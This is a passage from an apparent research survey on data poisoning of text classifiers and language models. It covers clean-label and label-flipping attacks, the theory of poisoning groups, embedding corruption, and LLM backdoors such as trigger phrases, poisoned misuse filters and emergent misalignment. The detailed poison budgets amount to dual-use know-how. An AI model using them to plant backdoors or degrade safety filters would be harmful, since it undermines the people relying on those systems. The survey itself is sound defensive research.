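All of these attacks need some control over the labels. An attacker without it has to use clean-label poisoning, which researchers have studied in text mainly with backdoors. Those studies report poison as a percentage of the whole training set, so their figures aren't comparable with α.

The attack is much harder when the poisoned texts have correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call any review containing the meaningless word "cf" positive. With label flipping, they add "cf" to negative reviews and label these "positive". The classifier initially predicts "negative" for these reviews, so the loss is high. Only "cf" distinguishes them from other negative reviews, so the classifier learns to rely on that word. With correct labels, the attacker adds "cf" to positive reviews. The classifier already judges these correctly from the rest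 of the text, so the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the weight on "cf".

In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) compared label flipping with clean-label poisoning, using BERT and about 60,000 short film-review texts. Label flipping needed fewer than 300 poisoned texts for the trigger to work every time, while the clean-label attack needed almost 3,000. On a set of emails for spam detection, the clean-label attack needed more than 10,000, and by then the set contained so many legitimate emails that overall accuracy had fallen from 99% to 53%.

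They made the correctly labelled texts harder to classify. They used an existing program to swap words in a positive review until a classifier labelled it negative, although a person would still call it positive. In one example, the program changed "extravagant confidence" to "extreme confidence". The loss on such a text is high again, so training pushes the classifier to learn from the trigger. With this change, the attack needed only about a fifth as many poisoned texts. A separate classifier guided the swaps, so the attacker again needs only a stand-in for the one under attack.

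In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) put triggers into texts that a model had already misjudged or was unsure about, instead of rewriting texts to make them hard to classify. On film reviews and hate speech, this made four older attacks more effective, and in many cases the improved attacks beat BITE, a leading clean-label method.

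Large language models can also write the poisoned texts. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) had several models rewrite film reviews in a slightly unusual style, such as informal internet language, which served as the trigger. When Llama 3 wrote the poisoned reviews in the informal style, a number equal to 5% of the 6,920 training reviews was enough to make the classifier give the attacker's label to 97% of test reviews in that style. Seven students who tried to pick out the poisoned reviews missed 64% of them. An older attack, which inserts the phrase "I watch this 3D movie", succeeded about as often (96%), but the students missed only 22% of its poisoned reviews.

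Subtler poisoning can be less effective, though. When Llama 3 paraphrased the reviews in its ordinary style, the students overlooked 94% of them, but the attack worked only 11% of the time.

You and Lowd also asked the students whether the reviews were positive or negative. The students agreed with the label on 93% of ordinary reviews, all of the reviews in informal style, 69% of those with the 3D phrase, and only 18% of those from an attack that forces every review into one sentence pattern. The sample was small, about 20 reviews per attack, but 18% is so low that this last attack was mostly label flipping. Some earlier successes of clean-label poisoning were probably easier to achieve than they seemed.

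All of these methods use a trigger, so they don't show what it would take to make a classifier misjudge a whole group of unedited texts using correctly labelled poison. Song and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took a clean-label attack from 2022, which places correctly labelled texts near one target sentence in embedding space, and aimed it at the centre of a cluster of claims. In the largest COVID-19 cluster, it flipped 14 of 30 unseen posts, while their own method flipped all 30. It flipped 19 of 364 in the largest cluster of a set of misinformation tweets, and none of 16 in a set of US senators' tweets. The comparison is a little unfair, since the older attack was designed for single sentences and their own method had control of the training. Still, it suggests that the effect of correctly labelled poison spreads through a group much less readily than that of mislabelled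 poison, at least with that method. The focused attack on SpamBayes did work with correct labels, but that filter scores each word separately, which makes it much easier to manipulate.

### Changing what words mean

An attacker can also corrupt the embeddings that a classifier starts from, without changing the labelled data. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster et al., 2020) demonstrates this on GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that learn one fixed embedding per word from large public collections such as Wikipedia or Twitter.

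Both methods place two words close together if they occur in similar surroundings, and also if they often occur near each other. For GloVe, the part that depends on occurring together is roughly proportional to

max{log C(u, v) − b(u) − b(v), 0}

where C(u, v) counts how often the words u and v appear near each other, giving more weight to closer pairs, and b is a discount that is larger for common words. An attacker can work backwards from such expressions. They decide where a word should move, calculate which counts would have to rise, and add text to the collection that raises them. Because the count enters through its logarithm, going from 1 to 10 joint occurrences has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so rare and invented words are probably the cheapest to move.

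Schuster and colleagues needed only a small sample of the victim's text collection to plan the attack. They got a chosen résumé to the top of search results for terms such as "iOS", hid company names from a program that finds names in text, and made a translation system confuse an invented word with an English word of their choice, whatever the target language. Filtering out unnatural sentences didn't stop the attack, because they could add sentences that a language model scored as natural as real ones from the collection.

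None of these three tasks is text classification, but the change would also affect a classifier built on the same embeddings. Moving one word's embedding shifts the representation of every text that contains the word, so the attacker can target a group of texts without changing any labels. The attack doesn't apply directly to BERT, which computes a word's embedding separately for each sentence.

The wider idea of corrupting the text from which a model learns language also applies to large language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that text outsiders plant on the web can reach these models' training data at a practical scale. Languages with little text online look especially exposed, since an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the total. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also make it easier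 to write text that gets past the filters, though how much this would help an attacker is still unknown.

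## Why mislabelled examples can mislead a classifier about a whole group

Label flipping adds ordinary posts with wrong labels to the training data, and the classifier then misjudges other posts that were not in that data. The usual explanation is that training data mixes many groups, most of them rare, and a classifier can do well on a rare group only by relying on the few examples from that group. Whoever supplies most of a group's examples therefore decides how the classifier treats the whole group. Jagielski and colleagues turned this argument into a proof that no automatic defence can protect certain classifiers. The proof is short and almost correct, but real classifiers only partly meet its assumptions.

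### Rare groups and memorised labels

The argument began as an attempt to explain why neural networks usually fit the labels of their training examples almost perfectly, including the wrong ones. They can reach over 90% accuracy on the training images of ImageNet, a large photo collection, even when every label is random. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate classifiers need this kind of memorising, although standard theory treats it as something to suppress.

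Suppose a platform's training set contains a single post claiming that a certain spring water cures diabetes, labelled "misleading". If nobody ever makes the claim again, it doesn't matter whether the classifier learns that label. If the claim turns up once in every 50,000 posts, learning the label makes the classifier right about it in future. A single post can't show which of these is the case, so the best policy is to learn the label of every such post. Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two training runs:

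memorisation of example i = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i | trained on all the data] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i | trained without example i]

A classifier that doesn't memorise training examples can be considerably less accurate. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible groups, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and each of these that the classifier fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. With two categories, a classifier that guesses on these examples gets half of them wrong, so its error rate is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points above the 8.5% that the best possible method would reach.

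If the only post about spring water has the wrong label, the classifier should learn that label, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Most benchmark datasets contain few errors, mainly on unusual examples, and Feldman notes that training methods for them are therefore tuned to memorise aggressively. Memorising is sensible when the errors are accidental, but it also helps an attacker who mislabels examples on purpose.

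Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the argument on text with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The labels it memorised most tended to belong to unusual examples. In the most memorised tenth of negative film reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. On all three of their tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. This supports the claim that unusual examples matter, but it doesn't show that a memorised label affects predictions on similar texts. The evidence for that comes from images, where Feldman and a colleague found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set. Deleting the training picture made the model fail on its partner but had no significant effect on other test pictures. According to the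 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

### The majority in a group

If one post in a group of 500 about garlic has the wrong label, the other 499 show what the label should have been. Feldman says that memorising the error is then unnecessary and can do harm. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker needs more wrong labels than correct ones.

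Jagielski and colleagues call a learning algorithm locally dependent if it gives each group a single answer based only on the labels of that group's own examples. Suppose such an algorithm also makes as few training errors as possible. If 501 garlic posts labelled "acceptable" are added to the 500 labelled "misleading", answering "misleading" causes 501 training errors and answering "acceptable" causes 500. The algorithm chooses "acceptable" and applies it to every later garlic post. The labels in all other groups are unchanged, so collateral damage is zero. The 501 added posts make up 0.99% of the 50,501 training examples.

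If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random over the 50,000 posts, about five would land on garlic posts and change nothing. Real models also tolerate scattered errors well. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), randomly flipping 20% of the labels on Yelp reviews lowered the accuracy of three fine-tuned language models by only 0.6 to 3.7 points. The paper also cites an earlier finding that BERT withstands random label errors but loses much more accuracy when the errors depend on the text. By contrast, poison amounting to 2% of the training set lowered BERT's accuracy on one cluster of film reviews by 51 points.

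With more than two categories, a classifier learns the most common label for a group of similar texts, even if that label has no majority. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which neural networks still learned even though wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. This can happen when the wrong labels are spread across several categories, because the correct label can still be the most common. An attacker avoids spreading them by using the same wrong label every time.

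### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a training set D has n examples that fall into k groups without overlap, and the learning algorithm A knows which group each example belongs to. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if A is locally dependent and minimises its training errors on a two-way choice, there is a set P of at most n/k poisoned examples for which

Pr[A(D ∪ P) = A(D)] < 1/2

A small number of mislabelled examples will probably change the classifier. With 50,000 posts in 100 groups, the average group size, n/k, is 500. With 1,000 groups it is 50, so the attack needs fewer mislabelled examples when the data is more varied.

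The proof starts from the smallest group, which has at most n/k examples, since otherwise the groups would add up to more than n. The attacker copies every example in that group and gives each copy the opposite label. The group now has equally many examples of each label, and the training set would look the same if the attacker's copies had been the genuine ones. An algorithm with only the labels to go by can't tell which half is genuine.

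According to the published proof, the copies reverse the algorithm's answer, but they only produce a tie. The attacker needs one more example, which is why the garlic attack takes 501 posts. The size limit should therefore be n/k + 1 in the worst case, which makes no practical difference. The attacker needs fewer posts if some existing ones are already mislabelled. If raters had labelled 20 of the 500 garlic posts "acceptable", the count would be 480 to 20, and 461 added posts would be enough.

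A second part of the theorem gives a tighter limit when the smallest group is much smaller than average. If that group's share of the data is w, then fewer than 2wn poisoned examples are enough with probability at least 1 − e^(−wn/2). The factor of two allows for a sample in which the group happens to be larger than expected. In Jagielski and colleagues' example, there are 1,000 data points in five groups, and the smallest group has a share of 1%. Twenty poisoned examples are then enough more than 99% of the time, whereas the limit from the first part is 200.

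They also point out that the theorem applies only to purely automatic defences. A person who checks labels can determine which are correct, and in this simple model one trustworthy label per group would be enough, because every example in a group has the same correct label. The hard part is covering all the groups. A random sample of 300 checked posts misses any given group with a 1% share about 5% of the time, and matching that rate for a group with a 0.1% share takes a sample of about 3,000. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated set of test examples, but admit that building one requires knowing which groups an attacker might choose.

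### Partial dependence on the group

The theorem covers only the smallest group, which the attacker may not care about. Gupta and colleagues extend it to any group and loosen the definition of the learner. They call a learner δ-local if its predictions for a training example are within δ of its predictions for the example's group as a whole. With two labels, the probability of a given label differs by at most δ between that example and a random member of the group. At δ = 0 the classifier treats the whole group alike, and at δ = 1 the definition places no limit on it.

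Their attacker flips the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. For a group with a share γ of the data, they state that flipping 2γn labels causes misclassification with probability 1 − e^(−9γn/5). For the garlic group, γn is 500, so this would mean flipping 1,000 labels in a group of about 500 posts. The number is this large because the proof in the appendix allows for a group four times its expected size and takes half of that, although flipping slightly more than half of the actual group is enough. With 500 posts, 251 flips leave only 249 correct labels. An attacker who doesn't know the exact size could flip 300 and practically always succeed, because random sampling rarely changes the size of such a group by more than about 70 posts. Flipping takes about half as many posts as adding, but the attacker has to control labels already in the training set, as a dishonest contractor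 might.

The theorem applies only to learners with δ = 0, although the definition allows larger values. Gupta and colleagues argue that the same reasoning probably holds when δ is small. A weaker result follows directly from their definition. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the trained classifier gives the attacker's label to the poisoned posts 95% of the time. It must then give that label to new garlic posts at least 85% of the time. Fitting the correctly labelled posts equally well would require it to give new garlic posts the correct label at least 85% of the time, so it can't fit both sets. The definition doesn't determine which set it fits, but a method that minimises training errors will tend to fit the larger one.

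The evidence that real classifiers have a small δ is weaker than either paper suggests. Feldman's proof for linear classifiers such as logistic regression covers groups with a single training example and requires different groups to have almost nothing in common. For neural networks, Feldman argues by analogy, since their last layer behaves somewhat like a linear classifier and somewhat like a lookup of the nearest example. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof for certain wide, shallow networks, but it holds only if not too many labels are wrong. A group with half its labels wrong may well break that condition.

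### Neighbouring groups

Gupta and colleagues use an artificial dataset to illustrate how much the effect of mislabelled examples depends on the model. They scattered 25 groups of points on a plane, gave each group one of two labels, and added a few random label errors. They then flipped two thirds of the labels in one group (α = 2) and trained models of increasing size. The boundary barely moved for logistic regression, which can only separate the two categories with a straight line. The boundary of a neural network with two layers and 300 nodes bent around the poisoned group, and the network assigned that area the attacker's label. The evidence is pictures of the boundaries, without damage figures, but the difference is easy to see.

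The straight line stayed in place because moving it would have misclassified correctly labelled groups nearby. Correctly labelled posts on a similar topic could protect the garlic group in a similar way. Suppose the training set also contains 300 posts claiming that onions cure measles, all labelled "misleading", and the model can't distinguish them from the garlic posts. The two sets then act as one group with 800 correct labels, so the attacker needs 801 mislabelled garlic posts instead of 501. If the model can distinguish them, the onion posts don't provide this protection.

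Simple models can be vulnerable too. Jagielski and colleagues fooled logistic regression on an artificial dataset with only three groups of 20 points by adding 30 poisoned points to one group. Success seems to depend on whether the model is flexible enough to classify one group differently from its neighbours, and even a linear model may be flexible enough when there are few groups.

### Gradual damage

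Target damage rises gradually with α, rather than jumping from near zero to total at α = 1 as it would if classifiers took a majority vote in each group. Jagielski and colleagues found substantial damage at α = 0.5, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones two to one, and no group fell to zero accuracy even at α = 2.

Voting on a smaller scale would explain both findings. Suppose a classifier gives each new text the label of its nearest training example, and the poison is spread evenly through the group. The nearest example is then poisoned with probability α/(1 + α). If the classifier takes the majority label of more neighbours, the results move toward an all-or-nothing vote. The first three rows of the table show this calculation for a group that the clean classifier always gets right. The last two show what Jagielski and colleagues measured on image models with all layers fine-tuned,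 averaged over the five worst-hit clusters. All figures are target damage in percentage points.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest example only | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Majority of 5 nearest | 21 | 50 | 79 |
| Majority of 51 nearest | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Photographs of faces | 24 | 39 | 43 |

The measured figures look more like those of a classifier that relies on the nearest few examples than one that takes a vote of the whole group. These figures come from the worst-hit clusters, so typical clusters would show less damage. BERT on film reviews fits the nearest-examples pattern less well, with under 4 points of damage at α = 0.5 and 30 at α = 2.

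On the photographs, damage hardly grew between α = 1 and α = 2. One possible reason is that the attacker ran out of new examples and, as with the film reviews, probably had to add most of them twice at α = 2. A duplicate is no closer to a new photograph than the original, so it would not change which example is nearest. But the film-review damage kept growing, so duplication can't be the whole explanation.

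Random label errors also suggest that a classifier relies on the labels of only a few similar training examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped 40% of the labels, which still left a 60–40 majority of correct labels in any sizeable group. Yet accuracy fell by 9 points for Llama-2, 16 for GPT-2 and 37 for Qwen2. Qwen2 ended at 58%, about what it would have scored by copying the label of one similar training example.

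### Errors that spread beyond the group

Local dependence also implies that poison in one group does not affect the others. Recent work suggests that this is roughly true of text filters. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes an attack on a filter meant to block attempts to misuse language models. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the filter wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless exam questions on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on other subjects. The rate was 98% for professional law and 47% for high-school biology. Poison aimed at econometrics also affected related subjects, probably including machine learning. When the poison targeted questions mentioning ChatGPT, the filter blocked 95% of them and fewer than 12% of those mentioning Claude or Gemini.

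Large language models that write free text can generalise much more widely from wrong examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's performance and safety dropped sharply when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect.

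Randomly flipped review labels did far less damage at twice that rate. This is plausibly because random flips have nothing in common for the model to learn, while thousands of pieces of bad advice share a recognisable character. The spread also follows a pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal response to particular questions before training on bad advice to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. This fits Feldman's remark that groups are products of the model's own representation and need not match categories that people would recognise. In a large language model, "bad advice" may be such a group, and it spans every subject.

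These were chat models fine-tuned on data with a much higher share of errors than 1%, so the results may not carry over to a classifier trained on a few hundred mislabelled posts. If they do, poisoned garlic posts could make a classifier built on a large language model more lenient about medical claims in general. That would do more harm than the attacker intended, but the wider errors would also make the attack easier to notice.

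## Which groups and which models are easiest to poison

The same poisoning ratio can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy on one group and barely change it on another. In the film-review experiment, for example, BERT lost far more accuracy on the clusters where it was most confident than on those where it was least confident. A classifier that only followed the majority label in each group would fail on all of them at the same ratio, so the differences must come from something else about the groups or the models trained on them.

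### Four models and 32 groups of comments

The main evidence on text comes from Gupta and colleagues, who fine-tuned four BERT-family models to recognise toxic language, using 269,037 comments from CivilComments. The smallest, BERT Tiny, has about 4 million parameters, and the largest, DistilBERT, about 66 million. The researchers attacked 32 annotated groups, such as harmless comments about Muslims. They did 1,626 poisoning runs in total, including those on a table of incomes and a set of celebrity photographs.

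Their attacker flips existing labels, so a poisoning ratio of α means flipping a fraction α/(1 + α) of the group's labels, which is half at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. The results at α = 2 therefore describe groups in which most labels are wrong, such as the group of 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, where 209 labels are wrong and 105 are correct.

The attack did more damage to larger models. On the comments, the largest model's target damage was 27% greater than the smallest model's at α = 1 and 45% greater at α = 2. These differences are relative, so if the smallest model had lost 40 points at α = 2, the largest would have lost about 58. On the income table the gap was 89% at α = 2, and on the photographs 22%. The pattern has many exceptions. At α = 2, DistilBERT, the larger model, was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups of comments and at least as accurate on the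 other 11.

Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. The 314 comments about Buddhists lost 2 points in BERT Tiny and 82 in BERT Medium. The average loss across all four models was 48, so BERT Small and DistilBERT averaged 54. Because DistilBERT is larger than BERT Medium, damage to this group may not have risen steadily with model size. The smallest groups lost only about 4 points on average, whatever the model. The largest groups lost many points in every model, and the four models ended within 2 points of each other. One group of 5,541 harmless comments about less common religions lost 79 points on average.

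The results for medium-sized groups fit the experiment with artificial points, in which a flexible model bent its boundary around the poisoned group and a rigid one did not. In a large group, the attacker flips thousands of labels, which Gupta and colleagues think is enough to move even a rigid model's boundary.

The damage also depended on the kind of data. A group making up 3% of the training set lost up to 80 points on the income table, compared with about 35 on the comments and 25 on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how easily a model can tell who belongs to the group. The income table lists each person's education, and comments about a religion contain a few specific words that identify it, but a model has to infer from a photograph whether somebody is old. If this explanation is right, the many paraphrases of one claim would be harder to poison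 than comments that name a religion. The figure of 35 is a rough guide at best, though, because the comments about less common religions made up only 2% of the data and lost 79 points.

### Why the smallest groups held out

Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small groups defined by annotations looks infeasible, because the models don't extend the wrong labels to the whole group. But the groups' labels, rather than their size, may explain this result, since the five smallest groups they tested all consist of toxic comments and the nine largest all consist of harmless ones.

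The two groups of comments about Buddhists show why the label could matter. The table gives the labels of these comments before and after an attack on either group at α = 2.

| Group attacked | Labelled toxic | Labelled nontoxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 314 |
| The 314 harmless comments | 249 | 105 |
| The 40 toxic comments | 13 | 341 |

Attacking the harmless comments reverses what the word "Buddhist" predicts, and a model can learn that from the word alone. Attacking the toxic comments doesn't reverse it, because the word already predicted "nontoxic". These comments are presumably toxic because of their insults, and insults are still labeled toxic in thousands of comments on other subjects. The classifier may also have missed many of the toxic comments before any attack, since harmless comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity in the data, by ten to one for Christians.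 In that case, its accuracy on the toxic comments could not fall much further.

The measurement is also imprecise for groups this small. The test set is half the size of the training set, so a group with 29 training comments has about 15 test comments, and each one changes the result by about 7 points.

Small groups of texts can be vulnerable to poisoning. The film-review clusters averaged only about 125 reviews, and some lost far more accuracy than the smallest groups of comments did.

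### The position of a group

Rose and colleagues compared thousands of groups using one type of model, the linear support vector machine, which separates two categories with a straight boundary, much as logistic regression does. Neither of their datasets contained text.

One study defines the difficulty of attacking a group as the size of the smallest successful set of poisoned examples divided by the size of the clean training set. Its attack is stronger than label flipping. The attacker starts with a target model, a classifier that already makes the desired mistakes, and picks poisoned examples that pull training toward it. The choice of target model matters a lot. Against one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned examples with a good target model and 647 with a poor one.

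Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 artificial sets of points on a plane, varying how far apart the two categories lay and how many labels were random, which gave them 12,317 groups to attack. Where the categories overlapped, nearly every group was easy to poison. In one such set of 2,000 points, 70 poisoned points were enough for the hardest of the groups they illustrate. Where the categories were well separated, the poison needed ranged from about 5% of the training set to almost 36%, depending on the group. Two of these groups were similar in size, accuracy and distance from the boundary, yet one needed twice as much poison as the other.

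The groups differed in where the rest of the data lay. Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors of how hard a group is to poison: the clean classifier's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, the group's size, and a measure they call the model loss difference. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty, and this also held for the 2,736 groups they attacked on the income table.

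Let f be the classifier trained on the clean data D, and L(f, D) its total loss there. Consider every classifier g that gives the attacker's label to at least half of the group. Then

loss difference = min L(g, D) − L(f, D)

where the minimum is over those classifiers g. It is the smallest rise in loss on the clean data that comes with getting the group wrong. In practice Rose and colleagues took the lowest value from a set of candidates that they produced by label flipping.

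A little algebra shows why this should predict difficulty. Leaving aside the penalty that training places on large weights, an algorithm that trains on the clean data plus poison P prefers g to f only if L(g, D) + L(g, P) < L(f, D) + L(f, P). Rearranged, this is

L(f, P) − L(g, P) > L(g, D) − L(f, D)

The left-hand side is how much better g fits the poisoned examples, and the right-hand side is how much worse it fits the clean data. For the best g, the right-hand side equals the loss difference. Each poisoned example adds a limited amount to the left-hand side, so an attacker needs many of them when the loss difference is large.

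Suppose f gives "misleading" a probability of 0.95 on each of the 500 garlic posts, and g gives it 0.05 but agrees with f on everything else. The loss on each post rises from 0.05 under f to 3.00 under g, so the total loss difference is about 1,470. Each added post labelled "acceptable" offsets 2.94 of that difference, so the attacker needs just over 500 of them, as in a majority vote. If the model can't distinguish the 300 onion posts from the garlic posts, g gets those wrong too. The loss difference then rises to about 2,360, and the attacker needs just over 800 posts. The measure therefore accounts for protective neighbours without anyone having to specify which groups are neighbours.

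Part of the correlation may come from the method, because Rose and colleagues computed the loss difference with the same candidate models that they used as targets for the attack. A group with a good candidate would therefore do well on both the loss difference and the attack. The measure also takes a lot of computation for a model like BERT, because the owner would have to train at least one deliberately wrong classifier for every group. It has not been tested on text.

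Rose and colleagues also looked for a way to predict from a group's description how easy it is to attack. Each group on the income table contained only people who earned $50,000 or less. Among groups of similar size that the clean classifier got entirely right, a group tended to be easier to attack if many other people who fit its description earned more than that. But difficulty still varied widely between groups whose descriptions fit a similar share of higher earners. Female clerical workers with the relationship status "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, and those listed as "unmarried" had 0.02. The first group needs more than three times as much poison as the second, which would be hard to guess from their descriptions.

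### Does group size matter?

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups suffer more damage, while Rose and colleagues found no clear link between a group's size and how difficult it is to poison. The two teams studied different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Gupta and colleagues fixed the ratio of poison to group size, so larger groups received more poison. At α = 2, the smallest group had 19 wrong labels and the largest had more than 20,000. Rose and colleagues instead asked how much poison a group needs, and found that the amount doesn't depend on the group's size. If so, an attack at a fixed ratio will fall short in small groups and succeed in large ones. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern, including a sharp bend in the relation between size and damage.

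Both results do conflict with a majority vote in each group, under which the poison needed would grow in proportion to the group.

The studies also differ in how they handle groups that the clean classifier already gets wrong. Rose and colleagues dropped them, which removed 9,591 of 21,908 artificial groups and 1,602 of 4,338 on the income table. Gupta and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy, so such a group stays in the results and looks resistant. This may be true of some of their small toxic groups. The models differ too. A linear model can hardly treat a group separately from the data around it, so that data matters more than the group's size, but this may not hold for BERT. Neither study isolated the effect of size by varying it while keeping the label and the number of wrong labels fixed.

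### Inputs that a model learns late

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an owner can find the vulnerable inputs by watching an ordinary training run, in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, which also appeared as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They used image classifiers, and each attack targeted a single test picture. They trained clean models several times and recorded, for each picture, the share of all passes through the data after which the model classified it correctly. They expected pictures with a high share to be hard to poison.

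On CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, Witches' Brew succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 pictures with the highest share and 94% of the time against the 50 with the lowest. In a separate test on ten hard targets, raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The finished model's confidence didn't show which pictures were easier to attack. In one comparison, the model was more than 99.8% sure of both sets of pictures, but the attack succeeded on 91% of those it had learned less steadily and on 47% of the others. Ranking pictures by this share failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories and only 500 training pictures in each. One attack there did worst on the pictures that should have been easiest, with 25% success against 66% for the supposedly hard ones.

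This seems to conflict with the film review results, where the clusters on which BERT was most confident lost the most accuracy. The difference comes partly from how the experiments measure success. Target damage is a drop in accuracy, so a cluster with 60% accuracy can't lose more than 60 points. Xu and colleagues instead count how often the classifier outputs the attacker's label, and an input near the decision boundary needs only a small push to get that label. Groups that the classifier handles badly are therefore easier to flip even though they have less accuracy to lose, so a ranking of groups by vulnerability depends on whether it measures ease of flipping or lost accuracy.

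### Larger language models

The text classifiers in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain whether the results hold for larger models. Most work on larger models is on text generation, where there is no correct label to flip.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. In the experiment closest to a group attack, the harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Larger models picked up the bias more strongly and also became more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, with its larger versions apparently less affected. Bowen and colleagues left out label flipping because they considered it mainly relevant to classifiers. They do describe an earlier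 backdoor attack, which used chosen phrases in the text to make language models misjudge the sentiment of documents. The model with 770 million parameters labeled 40% of the negative documents positive, and the versions with 3 and 11 billion did so nearly every time.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of size among 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones. In the main experiment, each poisoned example was a request for a poem with a given title, and the answer included something the attacker had chosen, such as a year. This is a group attack on a chat model, where the group is all requests for a poem. The chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other kinds of request.

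When the poisoned poems mentioned various years, the models then mentioned a year in 77.9% of new poems. The examples contained only 7 different years, but the models produced 39 on average, and 82% of the years they wrote had never appeared in the poison. The rate was 59.4% for places and 51.4% for animals, but only 12.7% for personal names, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Sun and colleagues suggest that years and places are small, well-defined sets, while names are too varied for a model to generalise from ten examples. These results concern what a model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about which inputs a classifier will treat alike, but they fit the finding that clusters are easier to poison than annotated groups.

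Model size probably matters less once a model is big enough to learn a group separately. That would fit the large gaps between BERT Tiny and BERT Medium, the levelling-off above 3 billion parameters in the sentiment experiment, and the lack of a size effect in *PoisonForge*. It fits less well with Bowen and colleagues' results, where the trend continued across the whole range of model sizes, although it was modest and varied between model families.

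Training settings can matter more than size. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues got an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model alone and trains a small set of added numbers, and 4.7% when they trained all of the model's numbers. They attribute the gap to dilution, since LoRA confines the update to a smaller space where the poison has more effect. But they also used a learning rate, the size of each training step, that was ten times higher for LoRA. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an experiment on one model family in which a twofold difference in learning rate alone decided whether a similar attack worked. Much of the gap in *PoisonForge* may therefore come from the learning rate. Two companies that fine-tune the same model on the same poisoned data could get very different results if their training settings differ.

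### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger training set did little to protect language models against backdoors. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

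These were chat and text-writing models, poisoned using a trigger phrase. No clean text contains the phrase, so no amount of clean data contradicts the poison. A target group normally does have clean examples with correct labels, so adding clean data should dilute the poison only if it includes more texts from that group. The finding of Souly and colleagues is compatible with the idea that the poison's effect depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples within the group.

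Poisoning may also require a minimum number of poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor attack on a language model fine-tuned to spot malicious instructions. The trigger worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples and more than 90% of the time with the largest numbers tested, up to 24. At 22 examples, the outcome depended heavily on which examples the attacker used. The smallest groups of comments in the CivilComments study had between 19 and 30 wrong labels at α = 2, so they may have fallen below a similar minimum.

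The attacker in that study could only flip the labels of existing comments, so the amount of poison could not exceed the size of the group. An attacker who can add posts does not have this limit. A rumour that started last week may have five correctly labelled posts in the training set, and adding 300 mislabelled ones would give α = 60. By the reasoning above, such a group should be among the easiest to poison, but none of these experiments tested one.

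## Finding poisoned groups in the training data

The owner of a classifier usually doesn't know which group an attacker would choose, so the obvious defence is to filter suspicious examples out of the whole training set. Researchers had built several such filters, for either availability attacks or backdoors, before group attacks were named. Jagielski and colleagues tested four of them against group attacks on film reviews and photographs of faces. The filters sometimes helped on faces but did very little on text.

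### High losses and unusual gradients

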